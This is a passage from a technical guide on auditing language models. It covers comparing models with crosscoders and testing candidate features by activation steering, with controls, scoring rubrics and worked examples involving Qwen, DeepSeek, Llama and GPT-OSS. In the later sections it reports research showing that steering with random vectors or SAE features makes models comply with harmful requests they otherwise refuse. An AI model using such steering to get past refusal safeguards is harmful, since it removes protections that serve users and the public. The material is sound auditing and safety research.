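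Suppose that two models refuse a request when the evidence of danger adds up to at least 5. Model A has one feature for requests about explosives, which contributes 6. Model B has separate features for chemistry, weapons and intent to harm, which contribute 2 each. Both models reach a total of 6 and refuse the same request, but a crosscoder may classify the explosives feature as exclusive to A. Steering would also make the models look more different than they are, because turning on A's feature at its normal strength causes a refusal, while turning on any one of B's features does not.

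Jiralerspong and Bricken offer this only as speculation, and similar refusals would also be expected if the dictionary had wrongly split a shared feature. Separately, Barez and colleagues report that studies of models during training have found that the components carrying out an algorithm can change while the algorithm stays the same. If this can happen within one training run, two models from different companies could differ at least as much in how they produce the same behaviour.

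An auditor can often recognise these cases before steering by giving both models the same prompts on the feature's subject. If the answers are alike, the feature doesn't correspond to a difference in behaviour on those prompts. The copyright feature does correspond to a difference, since GPT-OSS refused requests for copyrighted text and DeepSeek did not.

Similar answers are a weaker reason to drop a feature if the auditor wants to know whether the new model is safe, not just whether it has changed. Both models might give the same bad medical advice. Two models that refuse the same ordinary requests might also respond differently to a jailbreak, especially if one relies on a single feature that an attacker can suppress and the other relies on several. So the auditor should include some difficult prompts in the comparison.

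### Narrow features that accompany a broader one

Jiralerspong and Bricken found four politically relevant features in Llama and Qwen that had readable explanations but no consistent effect under steering. The two in Qwen concerned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the origins of Covid-19. The two in Llama concerned Native American history and political rhetoric against supposed enemies of conservative values. The researchers suspect that such features are narrower aspects of a broader feature that controls the behaviour, or are only correlated with that broader feature.

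Suppose a question about Falun Gong activates both the Falun Gong feature and the broad CCP feature, but only the broad one pushes Qwen towards the official line. The Falun Gong feature would then be active whenever Qwen gave a censored answer on the subject, so it would look like a good candidate. But adding it to an unrelated prompt would do nothing.

Narrowness is plausibly part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because other narrow features had clear effects. Steering with the feature for Hong Kong, Taiwan or Chinese lending made Qwen bring up official positions in response to "What's on your mind?"

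The Falun Gong feature may also be a poor one that mixes two subjects. Its full explanation covers the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners and "objectivist philosophy emphasizing individual rights over collective interests". Objectivism is the philosophy of the American novelist Ayn Rand, and has little to do with Falun Gong beyond a concern with individual freedom. If the dictionary has merged the two subjects into one direction, steering with it might push the model only weakly towards each.

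The four features without consistent effects each appeared in only one of the five repeated training runs of the dedicated crosscoder, while the five features with clear effects each appeared in two to five. The sample is small and the explanations were only loosely matched, but this suggests that features that don't recur across runs are less likely to control behaviour. An auditor who has already trained several crosscoders could test the recurring features first.

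The auditor can test whether a broader feature is responsible by asking the model about Falun Gong and ablating the broad and narrow features separately. If ablating the broad feature changes the answer and ablating the narrow one does not, the narrow feature was probably just active alongside the broad one without affecting the answer. If ablating the narrow feature also changes the answer, that feature contributes, and steering on unrelated prompts was the wrong test for it. Adding the broad feature while suppressing the narrow one would show whether the broad feature's effect depends on the narrow one.

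### Whether clear or predictive features are better candidates

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how clearly features can be explained and how well they steer behaviour, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The SAEs covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and the researchers measured steering with AxBench's scoring method.

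In comparisons between two SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active features per token. At about 160 and 320 active features it was 0.18, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in groups of 15 SAEs. The crosscoders of Jiralerspong and Bricken had about 200 active features, so their detection scores may be weak predictors of which features will steer well.

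The researchers also tried choosing features by how much boosting each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This selects for any large effect, whether it makes the predictions sharper or more spread out, and doesn't require a list of expected tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. The average rose from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 0.292 by output score, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.255. For each SAE, the researchers kept whichever group of features steered best, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

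The percentage gain in steering score from this selection had a correlation of about −0.07 with interpretability. The paper takes this as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could gain less and still have the highest final steering scores. The correlation before selection is more useful, and it supports a modest preference for clear explanations.

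Selecting features because they predict a behaviour isn't reliable either. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. Across eight sets of questions, a classifier could partly predict errors from feature activations at the end of the prompt. Given one wrong and one right answer, it ranked the wrong one as more likely to be wrong about 72% of the time.

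Many features could predict errors for uninteresting reasons, such as responding to the letter A when A was often wrong. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore varied the prompt layout and answer order, and excluded features that depended strongly on layout, answer order, answer letter, topic or length. Further filters, including one for how directly a feature's vector favoured the right or wrong answer, left 55 features for the main tests. The researchers removed each feature, set it to its average, or raised it by three different amounts. For each setting, they used up to ten questions on which the feature was most active.

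Changing the selected features within the question or the answer options corrected only 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. These changes made 35 wrong answers right but also made 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, changing random features shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing the selected ones did.

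Their adapted version of another method, HalluSAE, chose features that shifted answer preferences far more but did not correct significantly more errors. It predicted errors only slightly better than randomly chosen features, scoring 0.775 against 0.761 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Of its 711 features, 95.5% failed the test for dependence on layout, letters, order or text. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of the four measures, so if the measures were independent, 59% of features would fail in any one setting by chance. The observed rate is much higher, and these features were active on more than half of the prompts, which also suggests that they responded to something general about the format.

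Multiple-choice errors are hard to correct by steering a single feature. A wrong answer can result from missing knowledge, a misread question or a preference for one letter, so there may be no common cause for a feature to represent. Refusing to reproduce song lyrics is a much more uniform behaviour, and one feature in GPT-OSS controls it. The low correction rate for multiple-choice errors is therefore not an estimate of how often flagged features matter in general. The comparison with random features is useful for other behaviours too, because disturbing the model's activations in almost any direction could change its answers.

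## Testing a feature by steering

To confirm a feature, the auditor checks that a recognisable behaviour grows or shrinks with the steering strength while the text stays readable, and that other disturbances of the same size do not have the same effect.

### The steps in order

1. Find the feature's highest natural activation in a large body of text.
2. Choose the prompts, the range of strengths and the scoring rubric, and write down what will count as a pass.
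3. Record the model's responses without steering.
4. Steer the model at each strength, upwards and downwards, and record its responses to the same prompts.
5. Have an LLM judge score each response for the behaviour and, separately, for coherence.
6. Repeat the test with controls, such as random directions.
7. Test the features that pass again on new prompts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken followed most of these steps for their main features, but they report no test with random directions.

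### The formula and its scale

They changed the model's activations on every token according to

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot s_{\max} \cdot d$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at the layer the crosscoder reads, and $x'$ is the vector the later layers receive instead. $d$ is the feature's decoder vector, $s_{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

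Take the copyright feature from the toy dictionary, with $d$ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and suppose its highest activation is 5. A token in the sandwich question has activations (0, 2, 0). At $\alpha = 1$ they become

$$(0, 2, 0) + 1 \times 5 \times (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 2, 4)$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ they become (1.5, 2, 2), and at $\alpha = -1$ they become (−3, 2, −4).

Without scaling by $s_{\max}$, the same strength would be large for some features and small for others. Adding 10 units would push the copyright feature to twice its natural peak, but would push a feature that can reach 50 to only a fifth of its peak. With the scaling, $\alpha = 1$ always adds the feature's strongest level in the data. The auditor can then use one range of strengths for hundreds of features and tell whether an effect needs a level that the model never reaches by itself.

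A single unusual token can distort this scale, because $s_{\max}$ is the highest of millions of values. Qwen sometimes produced activation vectors up to ten times the usual length, especially on the first token of a text. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded these outliers from the crosscoder's training loss. An auditor should also exclude them when finding $s_{\max}$, or steering at $\alpha = 1$ could be several times as strong as the feature's ordinary peak.

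Other papers set the scale differently. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) uses the average non-zero activation in each model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) uses the length of the whole activation vector, which averaged about 1,577 in a small Qwen model and 35 in Llama. A push of 100 units that would be slight in the Qwen model would therefore be overwhelming in Llama.

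No scale makes all features equally easy to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that a feature with many close neighbours crossed a refusal threshold at a much lower strength than an isolated feature from the same dictionary. The auditor therefore has to try several strengths whichever scale they use.

### Amplifying, suppressing, ablating or clamping

Adding the vector at $\alpha = 1$ brings a feature exactly to its natural peak only on tokens where it was inactive. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen level on every token and leaves the rest of the activations alone. For the copyright feature with a peak of 5, the options give these levels:

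| Natural level on the token | Amplify ($\alpha = 1$) | Suppress ($\alpha = -1$) | Ablate | Clamp at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppression therefore usually goes beyond switching a feature off and pushes the model in the opposite direction, to negative levels that the feature never has naturally. Ablation is the better test of how the model would behave without the feature.

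Amplifying a feature can reveal an effect on any prompt, but suppressing it mostly makes sense on prompts where it is naturally active. Templeton and colleagues tested a feature for code errors in both ways. Amplifying it on correct code made Claude 3 Sonnet invent an error message. Suppressing it on faulty code made the model predict the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

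Jiralerspong and Bricken tested Qwen's features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending on the prompt "What's on your mind?", and suppressing them had no interpretable effect. We can learn little from this result, because the features were probably already inactive on that prompt. Questions about Hong Kong or Taiwan would have been a fairer test.

### Choosing prompts and strengths

Open-ended prompts suit a first test because they allow unexpected effects to appear. Jiralerspong and Bricken used such prompts for their exclusivity score. Claude first rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the responses moved in some direction, ignoring any loss of coherence. A feature needed a rating of at least 3. But responses to open-ended prompts may never touch on the subject where a behaviour appears, so the auditor also needs targeted prompts.

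In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran a short test of features in Gemma 3 4B using 12 prompts. Four asked about the assistant's identity, four assigned the model a role and four asked for a story. The team generated three responses to each prompt at each of two steering strengths, −2 and 2, or 72 responses per feature. They grouped the responses by kind of prompt and steering direction, which gave six groups of 12. A feature passed if the judge saw the effect in at least 10 of the 12 responses in at least two groups.

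A test of this size is practical for a long list of features. Steering all 602 flagged features from the comparison of Llama and Qwen would take about 43,000 responses. The fuller test that Jiralerspong and Bricken used for CCP alignment, with 30 prompts at each of 17 strengths, would take about 307,000 responses.

Auditors have to test a wide range of steering strengths because some features have a coherent effect only in a narrow part of that range. Llama's floating-island feature had no visible effect at a strength of 3. At 5, Llama described itself as a floating island resort, and at 7 it wrote nonsense about islands.

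Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature above its natural peak to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, while steering changes only one. They typically tried strengths from −10 to 10, and found that values around ±100 made the model repeat itself endlessly.

Output can break down at much lower strengths than that. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steered selected features in four settings by adding one and five times their natural peak. The model's answer flipped in 5% to 22% of cases at the lower strength and in 30% to 68% at the higher one, but at the higher strength the output also broke down in 65% to 74% of cases. The auditor should also test strengths below the natural peak, where an effect is more natural and less likely to be a symptom of damage.

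The number of prompts determines how small an effect the auditor can detect. Suppose scores on a five-point scale vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The average score then has a margin of error of about 0.36 points with 30 prompts, but more than one point with three. Thirty prompts are enough to detect a one-point shift, provided they are not just rewordings of a few questions.

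### Scoring behaviour and coherence

Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude score the behaviour from 1 to 5, using a different rubric for each test:

| Test | Steered model | Strengths | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Qwen, DeepSeek | −4 to 4 | Discusses sensitive topics openly | Writes obvious propaganda |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | −10 to 10 | Treats America as one nation among equals | Presents America as the best at everything |
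| Copyright refusal, protected works | GPT-OSS | −4 to 0 | Writes the requested text | Refuses adamantly |
| Copyright refusal, harmless questions | GPT-OSS | −4 to 4 | Answers helpfully | Refuses adamantly |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | −4 to 4 | Never mentions GPT or ChatGPT | Mentions them six or more times |

The scores were converted to percentages, so that 1 became 20% and 5 became 100%. In the CCP rubric, a smooth refusal to discuss a sensitive topic scores 3. An average of 3 could therefore mean that the model refused every question, or that it was critical in half its answers and wrote propaganda in the other half. The auditor should look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

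Claude also scored each response for coherence from 1 to 5, because otherwise a model that just repeats one slogan could look like a success. Simple programs that search for repeated words are a poor substitute. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a steering strength at which the usual detectors flagged no broken responses, even though the variety of words had fallen to less than half its normal level. Only 12 of 96 responses passed a stricter check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

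### Controls

As their main control, Jiralerspong and Bricken also steered the other model. Its behaviour scores hardly changed, which they took as further evidence that the features are exclusive to one model.

They don't specify which vector they added to the other model, though. In a dedicated feature crosscoder, an exclusive feature's vector for the other model is zero, so adding it would change nothing. They presumably used the linear translation from the exclusivity score, but a bad translation could leave the behaviour unchanged even if the other model has the feature. Translating a few shared features the same way and checking that they still steer the other model would show whether this control works.

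Testing on unrelated prompts shows whether steering affects only responses about the relevant subject or everything the model writes. The copyright test included harmless questions for this purpose, such as how to water houseplants.

Steering with random vectors is a control that shows how much any push of the same size would change the score. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, scaled to the length of the steering vector, and keeps the same five for every prompt.

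*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) built its steering vectors from contrasting examples of a behaviour rather than from a dictionary. They shifted the behaviour by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no average effect. Vectors chosen to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did also failed to reproduce the effect, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation.

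Steering with a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards or away from writing about social events. At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the rate of social events by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with this random direction, the social-event direction raised the rate by 33.9 points or lowered it by 24.9. Those effects were large enough to be clear, but a five-point shift would not have been.

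An auditor can also use random directions to test the judge. Danilov and colleagues asked their judge to name the most coherent change across a feature's 72 steered responses, and a judge given that task may name a meaningless change. The auditor can measure how often this happens by mixing in responses steered with random directions, without telling the judge which ones they are.

Other features are a stricter control than random directions because the model uses them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, and the model wrote recipes with placeholder codes instead of ingredients. They then suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push. None of these sets produced the placeholders, but all damaged the text, with 8% to 54% of responses breaking down. In an audit, the comparison features should be active about as often as the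 flagged one and reach similar peak activations without steering. If steering with them raises the behaviour score just as much, the effect isn't specific to the flagged feature.

### Why features that pass need new prompts

An auditor who tests hundreds of features will see some pass by luck. Suppose a feature passes if it raises the score more than each of 20 random directions. A feature no better than a random direction has a 1 in 21 chance of passing, so if all 602 flagged features were like this, about 29 would still pass. With five random directions instead of 20, about 100 would pass.

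A second test on new prompts removes many of the false positives. Suppose 5 of the 602 features matter, and 80% of those and 5% of the rest pass each test. After the first test, the auditor has about 4 features that matter and about 30 false positives. If the tests are independent, about 3 features that matter and one or two false positives remain after the second.

Repeating the original prompts would not help, because Jiralerspong and Bricken used greedy decoding in their 30-prompt tests. With greedy decoding, the model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt at the same steering strength gives the same response every time. New prompts won't remove every false feature, because some irrelevant directions may raise the score on almost any prompt, and the controls have to catch those.

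Trying many strengths creates the same problem within a single feature. If the auditor picks the best of 16 strengths, its score will partly reflect luck. The auditor should choose the strength and direction after the first test, then check only that choice on the new prompts. The alternative is to correct for multiple comparisons by using a stricter statistical threshold. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at one of the lower strengths appeared to work in both directions, but neither result passed after such a correction. With hundreds of features, the correction becomes so strict that an auditor could easily reject a feature with a modest but real effect.

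### Political features in Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama

The CCP feature in Qwen gave the clearest result of the published tests. Across 30 prompts at each steering strength, amplifying the feature made Qwen's answers align more with the Chinese government's positions and suppressing it made them align less, while Llama's scores barely changed. Qwen's answers stayed highly coherent over the range of strengths in which its behaviour changed.

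Some of the effects appeared well within the feature's natural range. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen stopped describing Taiwan's status as complex and called the island an inalienable part of China. When asked about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, it praised government policy at a strength of 1 and gave more detail about detention, surveillance and forced labour at −0.5. The changes on the Tiananmen question came at somewhat higher strengths, 2 and −1.5.

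DeepSeek's CCP feature worked the same way, and steering with it had almost no effect on GPT-OSS. But moving away from the official line did not always improve the answers. When asked whether China was concealing ecological catastrophes, DeepSeek at −3 agreed that it was, gave no evidence, and called the concealment unintentional. Anthropic describes an answer about Tiananmen given with the feature suppressed as more truthful, which may be fair for that question. The CCP rubric did not score accuracy, so the test can't show whether suppression makes answers more truthful in general.

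Steering Llama's feature for American exceptionalism changed its answers only when the feature was amplified. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. With the feature amplified at a strength of just 0.5, it put the United States first for economic power, military power and innovation, among other things. The published curve rises with steering strength while coherence stays high. Qwen remained at 20%.

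Llama's normal answers about America were fairly balanced and probably already scored near the bottom of the scale, which may be why suppression had no notable effect. Qwen's 20% is the lowest possible score, so the control could have shown an increase but not a decrease.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether these were general features for propaganda or national pride. When they amplified the CCP feature and asked Qwen about controversial topics in other countries, it began to write about the Communist Party. A general propaganda feature would more likely have made it defend the other country's government. Similarly, Llama described the United States when asked to describe China, Italy or India.

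The examples from Llama used steering strengths of 4, 5 and 10, and the text was very repetitive at 5 and 10. The answer about Italy kept returning to the world's most powerful military and economy. A feature that simply made Llama write about America could also have caused this change of subject. The results on the 30 prompts about the United States are better evidence of exceptionalism, because the subject was already America and the judge scored claims of superiority.

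The features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending have weaker support. Jiralerspong and Bricken published sample responses to "What's on your mind?" at steering strengths from 1.5 to 3, but no scores across 30 prompts. The effects in the samples are obvious. With the Taiwan feature at strength 3, Qwen responded, "I am the only legitimate government of China".

### Copyright refusal and ChatGPT identity

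Steering the copyright feature in GPT-OSS also changed the model's behaviour in both directions. Suppressing the feature made the model refuse fewer requests for protected works, and amplifying it made the model refuse harmless requests. DeepSeek's behaviour hardly changed. Coherence fell as the steering became stronger, so part of the change in behaviour may come from general damage to the model.

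Suppressing the feature didn't make GPT-OSS reproduce the real works. At −4, it responded to a request for lines from Taylor Swift's "Love Story" with invented lyrics. When asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it offered to write something in J.K. Rowling's style. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that the feature controls refusal, not the ability to recall a text. GPT-OSS may never have memorised these works, or the steering may have damaged its recall. Asking for a famous passage that is out of copyright, with and without the same steering, would help to show which explanation is right.

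Amplifying the feature within its natural range had a milder effect than the refused sandwich recipe suggests. At 0.8, GPT-OSS's reasoning raised the possibility that an explanation of photosynthesis "might be considered copyrighted", but the model concluded that it could answer and gave a normal explanation. The feature evidently brought copyright into the reasoning, but not strongly enough to cause a refusal.

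The ChatGPT identity feature gave the weakest of the scored results. GPT-OSS reliably mentioned GPT or ChatGPT only at strengths where coherence had already fallen. At strengths 3 and 4, it repeatedly wrote that the user had said "You are ChatGPT, a large language model". This reads more like an instruction from the start of a conversation than a statement by the model about itself. The rubric also favoured repetition, since six mentions were enough for the top score. An auditor could instead ask the model who it is and score whether steering changes its answer at strengths where it still writes normally.

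### Reading the curve

Plotting behaviour against strength can reveal effects that a single strength would hide. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a small Qwen model with two features and measured the share of responses that showed a related behaviour. One feature's texts were about humans creating art, and steering with it changed how often the model used philosophical vocabulary. The other was active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Their strengths are in raw units:

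| Feature and behaviour | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art feature, philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Disclaimer feature, disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The art feature responds to steering as an auditor would hope. The behaviour increases almost steadily with steering strength, then drops slightly at the highest strength, where the first broken responses appear.

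The disclaimer feature is more puzzling because steering it in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At +500, the model had begun to write like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of the responses were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma gave a clearer result. At a moderate negative strength, every response used a collective "we", compared with 5.6% normally, and the text was as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this kind of coherent change to another behaviour a mode switch. The auditor should keep a feature like this but rewrite its explanation.

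A third feature, for metaphysical questions, also peaked in the middle of its curve. At +1,000, however, 89% of the model's responses were word loops or nonsense. The behaviour had disappeared because the model could no longer write properly, not because it had switched to something else.

A feature should pass if the behaviour consistently increases or consistently decreases over several neighbouring steering strengths, coherence stays close to its normal level, and the change is larger than those produced by random directions and comparable features. The result should also hold on new prompts. Steering doesn't have to be able to both increase and decrease the behaviour, since the unsteered model may already be at one end of the scale.

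A feature fails if its behaviour score stays flat until the text becomes incoherent, or if the controls change the score just as much. Before dropping the feature, the auditor should check that some of the prompts were on its subject. The result is unclear if the effect appears at only one strength, if coherence and behaviour change together, or if the score was already at the limit of the scale before steering. Smaller steps between strengths or better prompts may settle these cases.

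Without results for random directions, the published features can pass only provisionally:

| Feature | Effect on behaviour | Coherence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment, Qwen and DeepSeek | Both directions | Stays high | Pass |
| American exceptionalism | Amplification only | Stays high in the scored test | Pass for amplification, unclear for suppression |
| Copyright refusal | Both directions | Falls as steering gets stronger | Unclear at high strengths, promising at low ones |
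| ChatGPT identity | Amplification only | Falls before the effect is reliable | Unclear |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending | Visible in samples | No published scores | Unclear until scored on more prompts |

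## What a steering effect leaves unproved, and the outside checks

Turning up one feature makes Llama boast about America, and turning up another makes Qwen defend the Chinese government. These results look alike, but without steering, Llama gives fairly balanced answers about America, while Qwen refuses to discuss 4 June 1989.

### Four separate claims

An auditor might want to make any of four claims about a feature that has passed the steering test:

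| Claim | Evidence it needs | What steering supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can produce the behaviour | Steering, with controls | Direct evidence |
| The model normally uses the feature to produce it | The feature is active when the behaviour occurs, and ablating it then weakens the behaviour | A hint at most |
| The unmodified model shows the behaviour | Responses to realistic prompts without steering | Only the baseline responses |
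| The developer trained the behaviour in on purpose | Training data, instructions to trainers or statements by the developer | Nothing |

Llama's feature for American exceptionalism supports only the first claim. An audit that called Llama nationalist because of this feature would be wrong about the model people use. The third claim can also be true without the first two. GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025, whether or not it had a single feature for flattery.

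The evidence on Qwen's CCP feature supports the first and third claims and gives some support to the second. Suppressing the feature made Qwen answer a question it normally refuses, which suggests that the refusal depends on the feature. But suppression usually pushes the feature below its natural range, so ablating it on the same questions would be a cleaner test. If Qwen still refused, another mechanism would be producing the refusal.

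Jiralerspong and Bricken say they make no claim about where their features came from. Qwen could have learned the official line from deliberate training, from Chinese web pages or from the answers of other models. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the CCP feature in DeepSeek's model as a replication in a separate Chinese model, but DeepSeek made that model by further training the base version of Qwen3-8B, so both features may have the same origin. Testing the base version would help show at which stage Qwen learned the behaviour, but not whether anyone intended it.

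### Pushes that change behaviour for the wrong reason

The published tests steer the CCP alignment feature at up to four times its natural peak and the American exceptionalism feature at up to ten times. At such levels, the later layers receive activations unlike any in training, so their response may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined this problem with function vectors, which make a model carry out a particular task. The vectors that worked were much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.544, but three unrelated non-random vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector scored only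 0.175, so an auditor who used only random directions as controls would have wrongly concluded that the right vector's effect was specific.

The same experiments added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the subtraction came early, the effect disappeared. Adding the vector evidently did not start a process that the model then continued by itself, as it might have if it had recreated a natural state. Even the specific effect in Llama is therefore weak evidence for the second claim.

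Refusals are especially easy to disturb. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, gave several models 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Adding random vectors raised the rate of harmful answers to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In a test of 1,000 random vectors on all 100 requests, the average rate was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen. The damage was hard to detect in other ways, since Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point at the strength used.

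Steering with SAE features did about as much harm as steering with random vectors. SAE features also averaged 4.6% in Llama, although at a different layer. Of 1,000 features, 668 made the model comply with at least five requests it otherwise refused. One of the most harmful features concerned modal verbs, such as "could" and "should". An auditor who tested that feature only on refusals might conclude that it controls safety.

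This weakens part of the evidence for the CCP and copyright features. Suppressing either one makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but steering in a random direction sometimes does that too. In these experiments, random steering did so too rarely to explain cases where suppressing a feature removes most refusals, but nobody has published the rate for political or copyright refusals in Qwen or GPT-OSS. Amplifying the CCP feature gives better evidence, because random steering is very unlikely to make Qwen call Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

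Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a Llama feature for question-and-answer dialogue and used it to steer Qwen, which Alibaba made. In a published sample at a strength of 3, Qwen described itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. If steering with a feature unrelated to identity can produce this claim in Qwen, mentions of ChatGPT under heavy steering are weak evidence that GPT-OSS has an identity feature.

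Other studies of random directions give a mixed picture:

- *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. A plane made from two random directions had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models.
- *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched models between Chinese and English. Random pushes usually did much less than the language direction, but some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English.
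- In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, a random direction lowered the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at half the highest strength. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so an auditor who compared it only with the unsteered model would have reported a discovery.
- In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the control vectors had almost no effect on average. But the real steering vectors beat the 97.5th percentile of 20 controls at only 72.5% of the 109 settings tested.

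The last result shows that a steering vector can work well on average and still do no better than some random vectors at the strength and layer an auditor has chosen. The auditor should therefore test several random directions with the same model, prompts and strength, and look at the full range of their effects.

### Side effects

Steering a feature can change behaviour unrelated to its explanation. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* amplified features that control refusal. The model resisted jailbreaks better, including multi-turn ones, but scored lower on several standard benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

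Such losses can look like the behaviour an auditor is looking for. A model that has become worse at medicine will give bad medical advice, and one that has become worse at programming will write insecure code. The text may stay fluent, so a coherence score won't reveal the problem. An auditor testing a feature for medical misinformation should also test the steered model on history or arithmetic. If those answers get worse by as much as the medical ones, steering has probably just made the model less capable.

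*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also found side effects on safety. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. The paper investigates whether these effects arise because the trait vectors overlap with the directions that control refusal. Overlap doesn't seem to explain every case, since the harmful SAE features that Korznikov and colleagues tested were almost perpendicular to a known refusal direction.

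### Whether the dictionary found the model's own units

A feature can have a clear explanation and a real steering effect without being a unit that the model uses. Much the same team tested this a few months later in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits to what a model says about a subject, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

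One of the restricted versions was less random than this suggests, because its decoder vectors only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. That left up to 36% of each vector's squared length free to change, which allows a lot of change in a space with thousands of dimensions. The comparison still shows that good scores on these tests aren't enough to certify a dictionary.

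Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for crosscoders. It used 3,200 known concepts, ranging from common to rare. SAEs with the BatchTopK rule explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the concepts, almost all common. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders use the same rule, so the 81.7% of the variance they explain is weak evidence that their features match the models' own concepts.

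### When a feature can write but not read

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) audited SAE features in a tiny artificial network where the right answers were known. The network compresses 32 concepts into eight numbers and is trained to reconstruct them, with more weight on some concepts than others. Each concept is absent 95% of the time. The network dropped the ten concepts with the least weight and represented the other 22 well.

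Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers. A good one allowed four features to be active at a time, and a deliberately degraded one allowed 13. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the feature whose decoder vector lay closest to the concept's direction, counting an exactly opposite vector as a perfect match too. Each matched feature then went through two tests:

1. For ablation, Bal presented the concept alone, removed the feature and measured how far the network's output for that concept fell.
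2. For steering, Bal presented inputs without the concept, switched the feature on and measured how far the output for that concept rose.

Both tests divide the change in the intended output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio of 1 means the intervention changed the intended output no more than it changed the others on average.

The good SAE had a median ablation ratio of about 169. The degraded one had a median of zero because 17 of its 22 matched features (77%) were never active in 500 samples that contained their concept, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Bal calls these features causally inert and describes them as candidates for "acting on noise", meaning that an automated safeguard that relied on one would be responding to something other than the concept. The good SAE also had two inert features (9%), even though their directions matched almost perfectly.

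The 77% figure is the share of inert features among the best available matches, many of them poor. The abstract presents it as a share of features that met the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But of the 17 features, the detailed results name only one that met this standard, with a similarity of 0.92. In Bal's earlier comparison, SAEs with these settings had matched only about 11% of the concepts that closely.

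When Bal repeated the audit with tighter control over the computation, 18 of the degraded SAE's 22 matches (82%) met the standard, up from 11%, and three of those 18 (17%) were inert. Bal attributes the difference to training that settled on different weights. Because the share of good matches changed so much under the same settings, neither rate of inert features is a reliable estimate, even for this toy network.

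Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 handwritten concepts and a lower standard of 0.5. Seven features met the standard, and one of them was inert. That is 14%, but with only seven features, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 58%.

None of these rates applies directly to flagged features, because Bal started with concepts and looked for matching vectors, while a screen starts with texts on which a feature was active. A feature that is never active gets no explanation, so it can't be flagged.

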